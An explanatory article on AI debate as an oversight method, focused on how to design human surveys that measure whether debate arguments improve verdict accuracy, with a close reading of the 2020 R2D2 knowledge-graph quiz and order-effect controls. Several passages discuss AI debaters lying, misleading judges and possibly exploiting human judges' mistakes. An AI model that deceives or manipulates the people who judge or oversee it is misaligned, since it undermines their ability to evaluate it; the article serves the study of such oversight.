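# Do arguments from AI debates help people judge correctly? How to design the survey that tests it

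## Debate, judges and what a survey is asked to show

In AI debate, two AI agents argue for opposite answers to a question, and a judge who knows less about the matter decides between them. The judge may be a person or another AI model. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the procedure at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018). Developers train AI systems partly on human judgements of their output, which stops working once more capable systems produce output too complicated for a person to judge. A second agent that wins by exposing flaws in the first agent's answer might make the judging easy enough again.

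The outcome then depends on the judge. A survey can test people's judgment directly by having them read the arguments and give verdicts, and comparing those verdicts with the correct answers. But researchers have drawn quite different conclusions from such surveys, and a design that supports one conclusion may not test the others.

### The 2018 proposal

Under the 2018 rules, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They take turns making short statements up to a fixed limit, then the judge reads the exchange and names one the winner and the other the loser. Training therefore pushes both agents towards whatever convinces the judge, true or not. Irving and colleagues hope that the truth convinces best, and their central claim is that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

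"AI safety via debate" gives the example of two agents advising a traveller on where to go on holiday. One recommends Alaska and the other Bali, which sounds warmer. The first agent objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and the second replies that an expedited passport takes only two weeks. The judge doesn't need to have thought of passports, or to hear about beaches, flights and every other consideration. If both agents play well, each picks its strongest argument, so one short exchange is evidence of how other possible exchanges would have gone.

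A comparison with complexity theory, the study of how much computation problems require, makes the hope more precise. The judge, H, can run only quick checks, whose running time grows as a polynomial in the length of the question q. Alone, the judge can settle questions of the form H(q), the class P. If one agent may supply a piece of evidence x, the judge can settle questions of the form "there is an x such that H(q, x) holds", the class NP. If an opponent may then reply, the agent arguing for "yes" wins if there is an x such that H(q, x, y) holds for every reply y. When the number of turns may also grow polynomially with the length of q, the judge can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with a polynomial amount of memory, if both agents play perfectly. Irving and colleagues offer this only as an analogy. The agents in the theorem have unlimited computing power,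 and the judge never makes a mistake.

People make some systematic mistakes, such as belief bias, the tendency to assess an argument by one's prior beliefs instead of its logic. If one agent opens with a falsehood that the judge already accepts, the other may have no effective reply. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (2019), which calls for experiments on human judges, suggests that debate would make strong judges stronger and weak judges worse, perhaps with a threshold between them. Theory alone cannot determine which side of any such threshold people are on.

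In the first experiment, the judge was an image classifier rather than a person. Irving and colleagues trained it to recognise handwritten digits from six non-black pixels picked at random, and it named the right digit 59.4% of the time. Two agents that could see the whole digit then took turns choosing the six pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one it had declared in advance. The honest agent won on 88.9% of the images. With four pixels, the classifier was right 48.2% of the time when they were picked at random, and the honest agent won 85.2% of the debates. Selection by two opponents therefore beat random selection by a wide margin, but the judge was a small neural network, and the agents' only arguments were pixels from the image, which could be misleading but not false.

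### Cat or dog

Irving and colleagues also built a website where people play a different picture game. Two debaters see a photograph of a cat or a dog that the judge cannot see. One debater argues for the true animal and the other has to lie. They talk freely to the judge and draw rectangles, which the judge sees on a blank background, but what they say and draw may be false. Each debater may also reveal one pixel of the photograph over the whole game, and these pixels are the only information the judge can trust.

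Revealing one pixel can be enough to settle the debate because each exchange narrows the disagreement. Suppose the honest debater says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. The liar cannot admit that it is an eye, so he calls it a blade of grass. The honest debater answers that grass would also show green at the top or bottom of the rectangle. Eventually they disagree about the colour of a single pixel, and the honest debater reveals it. A debater who hears a false claim about a pixel's colour and does not reveal the pixel has in effect conceded the claim.

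OpenAI's *AI safety via debate* (2018), the post that announced the proposal, reports that the honest debater tended to win in informal play. This evidence is anecdotal, and the proposers left formal experiments to later work. Still, the game is well suited to testing whether a judge who starts with no information can reach the right answer through a chain of claims that ends in a checkable fact. The right answer is beyond dispute, the debaters know far more than the judge, and the supply of pictures is endless.

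The game is a poor test of much else. A judge could ask each debater to name as many details as possible in 15 seconds, which is easy for someone looking at a real cat and hard for someone inventing a dog. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* gives this as one way to ruin the game, and OpenAI usually limited the rate of the judge's questions to be fair to the liar. An AI agent might lie fluently at any speed, so even if honest debaters win among people, they might not win among AI agents. The judge also has no prior belief or bias to overcome, because cat and dog are equally plausible before the debate starts. Many disputes can't be settled by a single pixel, since two debaters can agree on every colour in a patch and still disagree about whether it shows whiskers. Debate's proposers thought it was easy to believe in debate for cats and dogs while doubting it for complex moral questions.

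### Accuracy, persuasion and agreement

A survey replaces the picture with statements. A statement here is one question or claim with a known correct answer. A human judge is a person who reads the arguments about it and gives a verdict; an automated judge is a model that reads the same arguments and does the same. Verdict accuracy is the share of verdicts that match the correct answers. The gain from the arguments is then a subtraction:

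gain = verdict accuracy with arguments − verdict accuracy without arguments

The figure for judgments made without arguments can come from a separate group that sees no arguments, called a no-argument control, or from the same people before they read any.

Suppose a survey includes the true statement "Lisbon lies farther west than Dublin". The honest agent points out that Portugal forms the western edge of mainland Europe, while Dublin is on Ireland's east coast, facing Britain. Its opponent replies that Ireland lies out in the Atlantic, beyond Britain, which is accurate but misleading. One hundred people answer without reading any arguments, another hundred answer after reading both sides, and an automated judge reads the same exchange. Here are three invented outcomes.

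| Outcome | Correct without arguments | Correct with arguments | Gain, in points | Automated judge's verdict | Readers who agree with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arguments help | 40 | 55 | +15 | True | 55 |
| Arguments mislead | 40 | 25 | −15 | False | 75 |
| People already knew | 85 | 85 | 0 | True | 85 |

The claim "The arguments raise verdict accuracy" is correct only where the arguments help. "The arguments move people" is equally correct where they mislead, because the shift is just as large. Where people already knew the answer, some movement could be hidden, since the total stays at 85 if ten readers switch to the right answer and ten switch away from it. One percentage is therefore not enough to distinguish arguments that help from arguments that only persuade. "People agree with the automated judge" is best supported where the arguments made no overall difference, and least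 supported in the one case where they helped.

Measuring agreement is still useful in practice. Human time is expensive, so Irving and colleagues suggested training a model to predict human verdicts and letting it judge most debates. Researchers can check how closely the model matches a person by showing both the same debate, even if they don't know which answer is correct.

Debate can affect AI judges differently from people. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had people judge debates between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 about little-known scientific and technological developments. The accuracy of people's verdicts rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it. When AI models judged debates from the same collection, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that may be due to chance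 (p = .068), while GPT-5.2's rose from 84.9% to 90.4%. A researcher who tested only one of these models could have concluded that debate helps or that it hurts, depending on the model, and neither result would have shown how debate affects people.

The human results also show why the calculation has to include accuracy without arguments. Accuracy after debate was 57.6%, less than eight points above chance, but it had risen 16.3 points from a starting level below chance. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), a study of claims about COVID-19, reported a higher accuracy after debate, 70.1%, but a gain less than half as large, because accuracy started at 63.2%. The studies used different statements and different people, so these figures can't be used to rank them. But final accuracy alone doesn't separate the effect of the arguments from what people already knew or believed.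 Both studies also tested consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for one assigned answer. Accuracy did not improve under consultancy, going from 51.3% to 48.8% in the newer study and from 61.4% to 60.0% in the older one.

### Why the researcher must know the answer

Developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can otherwise answer, but such questions cannot be used to test it, because without an independent answer no one can tell whether a verdict is right. *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* therefore proposes starting in domains where the experimenters know the answer and the judge does not. Irving and colleagues took the same approach when they gave the debaters information hidden from the judge, so that greater knowledge stood in for better reasoning.

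The survey needs statements that the researcher knows to be true or false but the judge does not. If people already know that Lisbon lies farther west, no argument can improve their verdicts, and the survey will show no gain. If the false answer is absurd, the honest side will win regardless of the debate. The judge also needs something to check, because two agents arguing over a coin toss that the judge never sees can only contradict each other. And if one agent can write out a complete proof within the length limit, the opponent's replies add little and the exchange hardly tests debate. Good statements are hard to find because these conditions conflict.

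An example in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* shows why it helps to test debates on questions with known answers. A layperson heard the whole of an informal debate between experts on theoretical computer science and chose the lying debater as the honest one. The layperson had misunderstood the question, and the honest debater never corrected the misunderstanding because they didn't notice it. The organisers could recognise the mistake because they knew who was lying. If they had asked only which side was more convincing, the debate would have seemed successful.

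Researchers can score only statements that somebody can already settle, so applying the result to questions beyond human reach takes further assumptions. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, by Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, sets out such assumptions and the research they still require. Irving, a co-author of that sketch, has asked for more experiments with human participants. In an undated comment, he judged the oversight experiments since 2018 too underpowered (roughly, too small or too weak) to detect obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments whose flaw the honest side cannot identify.

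### Ratings and verdicts

It is much easier to ask people how good an argument is than to test whether it helps them judge correctly. In *R-Debater*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked 20 members of a university debating association to score texts from four systems from 1 to 10 on qualities such as clarity, emotional appeal and factual authenticity, and then to pick a favourite. The participants chose the paper's own system 76.32% of the time. This is a sensible test for a tool that writes debating speeches. But one of the motions was whether society should encourage Generation Z to "rectify" workplace culture, which has no correct answer, so a reader's verdict on it could not be marked right or wrong. The scores for factual authenticity also record only what readers thought of the facts.

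Ratings could replace a measure of accuracy if people reliably preferred the arguments that led them to correct verdicts. Buçinca, Lin and colleagues (2020), in *Proxy Tasks and Subjective Measures Can Be Misleading*, found a case where they did not. Participants decided whether the fat content of a plate of food exceeded a given percentage, with advice from a simulated AI that was sometimes wrong. The AI explained its advice by either listing the ingredients it had recognised or showing four similar plates. Most participants preferred the version with ingredient lists (63%) and trusted it more (65%). But when the advice was wrong, they answered correctly 48% of the time with ingredient lists and 63% of the time with similar plates. When the advice was right, the two kinds of explanation did about equally well. The experiment tested explanations from one adviser with no opponent, and only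 65 people saw them, so it does not show that ratings of debates mislead in the same way, but it is enough reason not to assume that they don't. The experiment also measured how much the advice helped, which no rating scale could have done. The 18 people who got no advice were right 46% of the time, compared with 72% for those who got it.

Ratings are noisy too, even from experts. In *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026), two law graduates compared pairs of arguments for the same side of a case and marked the one more likely to persuade a judge. They agreed on 100 of 180 pairs, barely more than they would have by guessing. Models can agree with people more closely than that. *Argument Quality Assessment with Large Language Models* (2026) reports a Cohen's kappa of up to 0.493 between model and human comparisons of argument quality, where 0 is chance-level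 agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. But even a model that agreed perfectly with people could be misled by the same false arguments that mislead them.

The wording of the survey question determines whether a researcher measures verdict accuracy or opinions of the agents' performance. One instruction that Irving and colleagues suggested for judges, "The winner is the agent who said the most useful true thing", combines the two. Someone reading the exchange about Lisbon may well think the agent for Dublin wrote the better paragraph and still answer, correctly, that Lisbon lies farther west. To measure verdict accuracy, the survey has to ask which city lies farther west.

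## 2020: a ten-question quiz on arguments chosen by two agents

Two years after the first proposal, Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues at Siemens and Ludwig Maximilian University in Munich published *Reasoning on Knowledge Graphs with Debate Dynamics* (2020). In a survey, they showed people facts that two AI agents had picked for and against a statement, and asked whether the statement was true instead of asking for ratings. They concluded that the arguments were "informative" and that their automated judge was "aligned with human intuition".

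The group borrowed the idea of debate from Irving and colleagues but wanted it for a more everyday purpose, a fact-checking program whose users could see the evidence behind a verdict and overrule it. *Debate Dynamics for Human-comprehensible Fact-checking on Knowledge Graphs*, a short companion paper by Hildebrandt, Quintero Serna and colleagues (2020), describes a hypothetical case in which the program wrongly rejects the statement that Barack Obama is American because one agent has found a false record of his birth in Kenya. A user who sees that argument can enter the correct birthplace, Hawaii, and the program then reaches the right verdict. This works only if people can judge correctly from the arguments, so the group needed to test people as well as the program.

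### How R2D2 picks its arguments

The program, R2D2 (short for "Reveal Relations using Debate Dynamics"), works on a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as links between things. Each link has a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Michael Jordan – plays for – Chicago Bulls". Knowledge graphs lack many true facts and contain some false ones, so their owners want programs to check whether a proposed link is true. The statements in the quiz came from FB15k-237, a standard test collection with 310,116 links between 14,541 people, places, films and other things.

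Given a statement, one agent looks for evidence that it is true and the other for evidence that it is false. To make an argument, an agent starts at the statement's subject, follows one link to a second thing and then another link to a third. An agent may stay where it is for a step, so some arguments contain only one fact. The agents take turns until each has made three arguments.

Hildebrandt and colleagues illustrate this with the statement that Michael Jordan is a basketball player. The first agent points out that he plays for the Chicago Bulls and the Washington Wizards, both National Basketball Association teams. The second points out that he appears in *Space Jam*, a children's film, and plays for the Chicago White Sox, a baseball team. The automated judge classifies the statement as true.

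Both agents in this example use only facts from the graph, so they can mislead but cannot make anything up, as in Irving and colleagues' digit experiment. They also cannot answer each other, because each agent's choices depend only on the statement and its own earlier steps. Because the agents can neither lie nor refute each other, R2D2 does not test the central claim of the 2018 proposal. Hildebrandt and colleagues call R2D2 a first step towards debates in ordinary language, since a path through the graph is easy to turn into a sentence.

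The automated judge is a neural network. It converts each argument, together with the relation and object of the statement, into a list of numbers, f(argument, statement). It then adds up the six lists and turns the total into a score between 0 and 1:

score = σ(w · ReLU(W · Σ f(argument, statement)))

Here Σ stands for the sum over all six arguments, and W and w are weights that the judge learns from statements with known answers. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. If the score is above a set threshold, the judge classifies the statement as true. The researchers did not tell the judge who the statement is about, because they wanted its verdict to depend only on the arguments. The judge adds the arguments together, so their order and which agent picked each one do not affect the verdict.

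To reward the agents, the judge scores each argument separately, using the same formula without σ. If an argument scores r, the reward is r for the agent arguing "true" and −r for the agent arguing "false". Each agent does best by finding arguments that push this particular network's score furthest toward its side, and neither is rewarded for a correct verdict. The correct answers are used only to train the judge, and no human opinions are used. Since nothing in the training directly rewards arguments for helping people, a survey is informative about whether they do.

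Hildebrandt and colleagues checked that the agents had learned to argue for their own sides by removing one agent's arguments after training. The judge classified 18.8% more statements as true when it received only the arguments for "true", and 70.2% fewer when it received only the arguments for "false". The arguments clearly swayed the judge, but the researchers do not report whether its verdicts became more or less accurate, and the test involved no people. The sizes of the shifts are also hard to interpret, because the judge had learned to add up six arguments and now received only three.

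### The questionnaire

The group turned R2D2's arguments into sentences and put them in a ten-round online "AI Quiz", which they promised would take at most ten minutes. Each round gave a statement about an unnamed celebrity, such as "Person 4 has nationality Austrian", and six facts about that person. Respondents chose "true" or "false" and then rated their confidence as absolutely certain, rather certain, rather uncertain or absolutely uncertain (described as a random guess).

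Respondents were told to judge from the facts, without searching the web or discussing the quiz with each other, though they could look up vocabulary and basic definitions. They were also warned that some facts would be useless and told that guessing was part of the game. A further note explained that the facts had accumulated over time, so a person could have several nationalities or religions.

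The table lists all ten statements with their correct answers and one of the six facts from each round.

| Person | Statement | Correct answer | One of the facts shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Is female | True | Was nominated for the Oscar for Best Actress |
| 2 | Is an engineer | False | Is a writer |
| 3 | Is Jewish by ethnicity | True | Won an award for *The Pianist* |
| 4 | Is Austrian | True | Was born in Vienna |
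| 5 | Is a Calvinist | False | Is a Catholic |
| 6 | Is a Methodist | True | Belongs to the Church of England |
| 7 | Is a national of the Austrian Empire | False | Has English nationality |
| 8 | Is Armenian by ethnicity | False | Performed in *Home Alone* |
| 9 | Is female | False | Won an award for Best Male Country Vocal Performance |
| 10 | Is an author | True | Was nominated for the Oscar for Best Original Screenplay |

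The quiz has one true and one false statement for each of five categories: gender, profession, ethnicity, nationality and religion. Hildebrandt and colleagues say they generated the statements at random, but a completely random draw would almost never be this balanced, so they presumably drew one true and one false statement from each category. The balance is sensible because a respondent who answers "true" every time gets exactly half the quiz right.

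The correct answers are less certain for the false statements than for the true ones. The researchers make R2D2's false statements by taking a true link and swapping its object for another of the same kind, such as a different nationality. They then check only that the new link is missing from the graph. They acknowledge that a missing link means a fact is unknown, not that it is false. For example, Person 2, a writer, could have worked as an engineer even if the graph has no link saying so. There is little doubt about most of the five false statements, but a larger survey built this way would need someone to check the answers independently.

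Respondents saw the six facts in shuffled order, and nothing showed which agent had picked each one. To avoid biasing them, the researchers did not tell them what kind of project the quiz was for. The introduction mentioned only "an interactive question answering tool". Respondents therefore could not know that an agent had chosen three of the facts to push them towards the wrong answer. In the 2018 proposal, the judge knows that two opponents are arguing and can be suspicious of both. These respondents weighed facts of unknown origin, which is a different task from judging a debate.

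The researchers also left in the weak arguments. They write that filtering the facts, ranking them by score or grouping them by agent would have given a clearer outcome, but that they wanted an objective test. Showing only the best arguments would have made the program look better, but leaving the output alone meant that respondents saw some very strange ones. One argument about whether Person 7 came from the Austrian Empire was that he or she was a hairdresser, and that *The World Is Not Enough* had a hairdresser in its crew. In four of the ten rounds, at least two of the six facts also begin in the same way.

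### The Austrian director and the Methodist prime minister

Person 4 shows R2D2 working well. The statement is that this person is Austrian, which is true, and the six facts are:

- Person 4 directed *From Here to Eternity*.
- Person 4 directed *From Here to Eternity*, in which Ernest Borgnine performed.
- Person 4 produced *A Man for All Seasons*, which is available on Netflix in the United Kingdom.
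- Person 4 produced *A Man for All Seasons*, which comes from the United Kingdom.
- Person 4 was born in Vienna, where Arnold Schönberg lived.
- Person 4 lived in Vienna, where Arnold Schönberg also lived.

The two facts about Vienna presumably came from the agent arguing "true". No fact states that Vienna is in Austria, but people already know that. The mention of the composer Schönberg adds nothing. The opposing evidence, a film made in Britain, is weak because directors and producers often work abroad. A respondent needs only one of the Vienna facts and some ordinary knowledge to reach the correct verdict, as most did.

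Person 6 is harder. The statement is that this person is a Methodist, with a note that Methodism is a group within Protestant Christianity. The facts are that Person 6:

- held the position of prime minister, a position that also exists in Vietnam
- is a scientist, like Stephen Hawking
- was influenced by Friedrich Hayek
- has the religion Church of England
- is Caucasian, which is a risk factor for testicular cancer
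- held a government position in the United Kingdom, where *X-Men: First Class* was released.

Only one of these facts is about religion, and it points to a different church. The correct answer is "true", because Person 6 is Margaret Thatcher, who belonged to both churches during her life. Hildebrandt and colleagues accept that this made the question hard to answer correctly. Most respondents and the automated judge answered "false".

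The respondents who wrongly answered "false" reasoned sensibly from poor arguments. The agent for "true" had three chances to find evidence that Thatcher was a Methodist and found none. The instructions warned that a person could have several religions, so her membership of the Church of England did not rule out Methodism, but a reader with no other information had no reason to think she was a Methodist.

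A respondent could still have got it right by recognising her. A British prime minister who was also a scientist and an admirer of Hayek is easy to identify, and anyone who remembered her Methodist upbringing could then ignore the facts. Other rounds have the same weakness. Film enthusiasts will recognise the director of *From Here to Eternity* as Fred Zinnemann, and many people could name a friend of Michael Jackson who performed in *Home Alone*. The researchers removed the celebrities' names so that people would judge from the arguments, but people can still work out a name from six facts. When they do, a correct verdict may reflect what they remember about the celebrity more than how well the agent argued.

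A reader could also get at least eight of the ten statements right by answering "true" if any fact on the list supports the statement and "false" otherwise. This rule fails for Thatcher, and its answer for Person 3 depends on whether an award for *The Pianist*, a film about a Jewish musician, counts as support. The rule works so well because none of the five false statements comes with a fact that makes it plausible. For example, nothing on the lists suggests that Person 2 is an engineer or that Person 8 is Armenian.

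Respondents therefore had few chances to be misled. The most misleading fact in the quiz, that Thatcher belonged to the Church of England, is true but supports the wrong verdict, which most respondents chose. One statement is too few to show how people generally respond to such arguments, but this result means the high scores in the other rounds are weak evidence that people can resist a persuasive argument for the wrong answer.

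### Results

The group invited 109 people, and about two in five took part. It reported 44 participants in the paper and 45 in the supplement, without explaining the difference. It did not describe the people it invited or how it chose them, so readers cannot tell which wider population the respondents might represent.

Verdict accuracy was 81.8%, which is consistent with either 360 correct verdicts out of 440 (44 participants) or 368 out of 450 (45 participants). The supplement has a chart of the votes for each statement, but the paper's text gives no breakdown except which statement most people got wrong.

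Hildebrandt and colleagues then took the majority verdict on each of the ten statements. The majority was right on nine, a higher accuracy than individuals achieved, as often happens when votes are pooled. The automated judge was also right on nine and made the same mistake as the majority, on Thatcher's religion. The researchers concluded from this that people performed about as well as the automated judge.

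The judge was right 75.1% of the time on the full FB15k-237 test set, which covers many kinds of relation. Hildebrandt and colleagues reported 82.4% in an earlier experiment limited to the five categories that appear in the quiz. Nine out of ten is consistent with either figure, because ten statements are too few to distinguish a judge that is right 75% of the time from one that is right 90% of the time.

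Respondents were right more often when they felt sure. Verdicts given as "absolutely certain" or "rather certain" were correct 89% of the time, and the rest 68.4% of the time. The overall accuracy of 81.8% implies that respondents felt sure of about 65% of their verdicts, so roughly 30 of the 80 or so wrong verdicts came from people who felt sure.

A fact-checking program could use confidence ratings like these to send doubtful cases to a second reader. But some statements were easier than others, so the gap between 89% and 68.4% does not show that people can sense when an argument is misleading them. Almost everyone who reads that Person 1 was nominated for Best Actress will be confident and correct about that person's gender, while people who read a list of irrelevant facts about Person 8 may have to guess. To find out whether confidence tracks accuracy when the material is equally hard,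 the researchers would have to compare confident and unconfident verdicts on the same statement.

### What the researchers concluded, and what they doubted

Because the majority and the automated judge agreed in all ten rounds, the researchers concluded both that the judge matched human intuition and that the arguments were informative. But agreement can be high without any gain in accuracy, as in the Lisbon example. The survey lacked a no-argument control, so there is no baseline to subtract from its 81.8%.

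The automated judge may also have scored different arguments from the ones people read. Respondents saw the six arguments of a single debate. R2D2 picks its paths partly by chance, so in its benchmark tests the researchers ran at least 50 debates on each statement and averaged the scores. Hildebrandt and colleagues do not say whether they did the same for the judge's ten verdicts in the quiz or used only the six arguments respondents saw.

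The researchers read through R2D2's output and reported that they typically found reasonable arguments, but "quite often" also found ones that made no intuitive sense. They offered three possible explanations.

The first is that an agent arguing for a false statement may find little evidence for it. If nothing in the graph suggests that a hairdresser who died in Sunderland came from the Austrian Empire, the agent still has to produce three arguments, so it uses whatever it finds. People can easily reject such a weak case, which helps accuracy on easy questions. This would be less reassuring in a debate between more capable agents, which might find or invent better arguments.

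Second, most of the useful information tends to come in the first step of a path, as with Vienna and Schönberg. The researchers suspect that the judge largely ignores the second step. An agent then gets no useful reward for choosing that step well, so it chooses almost arbitrarily. People taking the quiz had to make sense of these second steps on their own.

The third explanation is that the automated judge and human judges know different things. In one debate, the agent arguing that Nelson Mandela was an actor pointed out that he was friends with Naomi Campbell, who had dated Leonardo DiCaprio. This looks irrelevant to a person, but the graph lists both Campbell and DiCaprio as actors, and people often have friends in their own profession, so the path is weak evidence that Mandela was an actor too. During training, the automated judge builds a numerical description of each person and thing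 that reflects its neighbours in the graph, so it can use connections that aren't stated in the argument. People, in turn, may know things that are missing from the graph. The same sentence can therefore be a good argument to the automated judge and meaningless to a human judge, or the reverse.

This gap limits R2D2's rewards, which train the agents to find whatever shifts the network's output but not to choose arguments that a person can follow. Rewards based on human verdicts, or on a model trained to predict them, would encourage an agent to add that Campbell and DiCaprio are actors, but also to exploit human mistakes.

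Hildebrandt and colleagues called the survey results encouraging and announced a larger study "in a controlled setting", with improved versions of R2D2 and other methods for comparison. That study would have shown whether R2D2's arguments help people more than those of rival programs. It is unclear whether it would also have included people who saw no arguments, since they called the comparisons "baselines", a word that refers to rival programs in the rest of the paper.

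### Whether anyone followed it up

No report of the planned study and no replication of the quiz have been found. The most similar later work, by another group, tests explanations instead of debates. In *A Human-Centric Evaluation Platform for Explainable Knowledge Graph Completion*, Xu, Ben Rim and colleagues (2024) built a website where people judge whether a program's predictions about a knowledge graph are correct, using facts that the program offers as explanations.

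They tried it out on a database of family relationships, chosen because anyone can understand it. They invited 30 people, and 23 completed the test. Everyone judged the same 14 predictions in the same order, with the first two as practice. Half of the predictions were correct. Half of the predictions came with explanations from a method that lists the facts that most influenced the prediction, and the other half with explanations from a method that finds a path connecting the two people the prediction is about.

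Testers judged 35% of the predictions correctly with the lists of influential facts and 83% with the connecting paths. They also marked more of the path explanations as helpful, an average of 1.64 per prediction, compared with 0.55 for the lists. Xu and colleagues had found out why in earlier interviews with five people. The interviewees looked for a chain of facts linking the two people, and they found explanations without one nonsensical. They wanted two or three facts and found more than ten confusing.

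R2D2's arguments often lack such a chain. A path always starts at the celebrity, but it can end anywhere. When the statement was that the physicist Richard Feynman was American, one agent argued that he lived in Queens and that Queens is in the USA, which leads to the answer. But the path from Person 4 to Vienna to Schönberg never reaches Austria. If the preference that Xu and colleagues found holds more widely, rewarding agents for paths that end at the object of the statement might make their arguments easier for people to use. However, such paths would be hard to find for many true statements and could make false ones more convincing.

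Xu and colleagues' experiment improves on the quiz by comparing two kinds of explanation using the same people. It shows that the choice of facts can greatly affect how accurately people judge. But each explanation came from one program supporting its own prediction, with no opponent. Because no group judged the predictions without explanations, we also can't tell whether the path explanations helped people, the lists misled them, or both.

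## What shuffling the arguments controls for

Hildebrandt and colleagues shuffled the six facts in each round of their quiz, presumably so that order would not favour either agent. People may give more weight to the arguments that come first (a primacy effect) or last (a recency effect). If the facts for the correct answer happen to be in the positions that get more weight, verdict accuracy rises even though the arguments are no better.

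### Why the last argument can weigh more

A standard account of these effects is the belief-adjustment model that Robin Hogarth and Hillel Einhorn published in 1992. In the model, a person holds a belief S between 0 (certainly false) and 1 (certainly true), adjusts it after each piece of evidence, and starts from the adjusted belief when the next piece arrives. In a simplified form, evidence of strength a for the statement and evidence of strength b against it change the belief as follows:

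after evidence for the statement: S + (1 − S) × a

after evidence against the statement: S − S × b

The full model adds weights for how sensitive a person is to each kind of evidence. Even without those weights, the formulas explain recency, because an opposing argument lowers a belief more the higher it already is, and a supporting argument raises it more the lower it is.

For example, a reader might start at 0.5 and read one argument on each side, both of strength 0.4. If the supporting argument comes first, the belief rises to 0.70 and then falls to 0.42, so the reader ends up leaning towards "false". If it comes last, the belief falls to 0.30 and then rises to 0.58, so the reader leans towards "true". The gap of 0.16 is the product of the two strengths, so order matters most when strong arguments conflict. When both arguments support the same side, the formulas give the same result in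 either order. *Recency Effects in the Auditor's Belief-Revision Process* (1990) singles out this prediction as important for auditors, who receive their evidence bit by bit.

Later experiments on people support the model on these points. *Order effects in belief updating with consistent and inconsistent evidence* (1993) reports recency when the evidence was mixed, and a larger effect when the conflicting items differed more in strength. The effect appeared whether each participant saw one order or both. It also persisted after training meant to help participants understand the task, so a warning in a survey's instructions may not remove it.

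Primacy is harder to predict. Hogarth and Einhorn expected it when people read a few simple items and give a single judgment at the end, because people then anchor on the first items and adjust too little for the rest. Their model predicts recency when people have to respond after every item, and *Number averaging behavior* (1970) had already listed experiments with that result. But Bond, Carlson and colleagues (2006) describe a distinction from Hastie and Park that divides the cases differently: judgments people form while reading tend to show primacy, and judgments they make from memory tend to show recency.

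The quiz put six short facts on a page and asked for one verdict, with the facts still in view. Respondents could reread them in any order, which may weaken both primacy and recency effects. Nobody measured whether either effect occurred, and it is not clear from theory which one to expect. A researcher therefore needs a procedure that works for both.

### One shuffle, many shuffles or a balanced set

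Hildebrandt and colleagues write that they "permuted at random" the statements and facts. Their printed form numbers the facts under each statement in a single order, and they do not mention reshuffling for each respondent, so everybody most likely read the facts in the same order.

That order may have helped respondents. The last fact clearly points to the correct answer in four of the ten rounds (in one, it is that Person 4 lived in Vienna), and in a fifth if Person 3's award for *The Pianist* counts as support. The first fact clearly does so in only one round, where it is Person 1's nomination for Best Female Lead. The shuffle raised accuracy if respondents gave more weight to what they read last, and lowered it if they gave more weight to what they read first.

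An invented example shows the size of the problem. Suppose that people judge 70% of statements correctly when order favours neither side. They judge 74% correctly when the last fact comes from the correct side and 66% when the first one does and the last comes from the other side. Now let a single shuffle put the correct side last in seven statements out of ten and first in the other three:

0.7 × 74 + 0.3 × 66 = 71.6

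The survey overstates accuracy by 1.6 points. A no-argument control would not reveal this error, because the 1.6 points would look like part of the gain from the arguments.

A split this lopsided is common. If each side has an even chance of coming last in each statement, about a third of shuffles will split seven to three or worse, in one direction or the other. Recruiting more people doesn't help, since 4,400 respondents would all see the same seven-to-three split that 44 see. Only adding more statements would make a single shuffle less likely to be this lopsided.

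If the arguments are shuffled separately for each human judge, their order still affects individual verdicts, but the effect largely averages out. In the example, with 44 people judging ten statements each, the remaining error would usually be below 0.4 points, and it would shrink as more people took part. If the survey software records the order each person saw, the researcher can also compare accuracy between orders to find out whether order had an effect. A single shuffle used for everyone doesn't allow this comparison, because every judge sees each argument in the same position.

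Counterbalancing removes the remaining chance imbalance by using each order equally often. With two arguments, half of the judges read one order and half read the other. Six arguments have 720 possible orders, too many for a survey of this size, but a Latin square gets most of the benefit with just six orders, arranged so that every argument appears once in each position. In the square below, A, B and C are arguments for "true" and D, E and F are arguments for "false".

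| Group of judges | 1st | 2nd | 3rd | 4th | 5th | 6th |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | B | F | C | E | D |
| 2 | B | C | A | D | F | E |
| 3 | C | D | B | E | A | F |
| 4 | D | E | C | F | B | A |
| 5 | E | F | D | A | C | B |
| 6 | F | A | E | B | D | C |

Each side comes first in three groups and last in three. Every argument directly follows every other argument exactly once, which matters if one fact changes how people read the next. The simpler method of moving the first argument to the end for each new group would put B directly after A in five of the six groups.

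The groups should be equal in size, so a survey needs a multiple of six judges, such as 42 or 48 rather than 44. Each group should move to a different row for each new statement, so that no group always reads the same side last. The square ensures that neither side benefits overall from its position, though order can still influence individual judges.

### Why a rebuttal cannot be shuffled

All three procedures depend on the fact that R2D2's agents never answer each other in the quiz. The statement that Person 4 lived in Vienna makes as much sense at the top of the list as at the bottom. In the 2018 holiday debate, however, the reply about expedited passports is confusing without the objection it answers. When debaters answer each other, the order of their turns is part of the meaning. A researcher can still exchange the two sides, but only if the debaters wrote their turns in a way that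 allows it.

One such way is to have both debaters write at the same time. Khan, Hughes and colleagues used this format in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), for debates about short stories that the judge could not read. In each of three rounds, the debaters saw the earlier rounds but not each other's current turn. Neither turn in a round replies to the other, so either can come first. They also left the letters A and B out of the debaters' instructions, so that a debater would not refer to itself or its opponent by a letter that would be wrong after a swap.

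AI models judged each of these debates twice, once in each arrangement. People remember what they have read, so human judges saw each question only once, with the order of the answers randomised. When judges could question the debaters, Khan and colleagues had to run separate debates for the two arrangements, because people addressed debaters by name or letter and swapping the finished text no longer worked.

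The swap changes both the order of the answers and their letters, because Debater A always comes first. A judge who favours the first speaker would therefore produce the same pattern as one who prefers the letter A. The swap cancels out both preferences but does not separate them, so a researcher who wanted to measure recency would have to vary the letter and the order separately.

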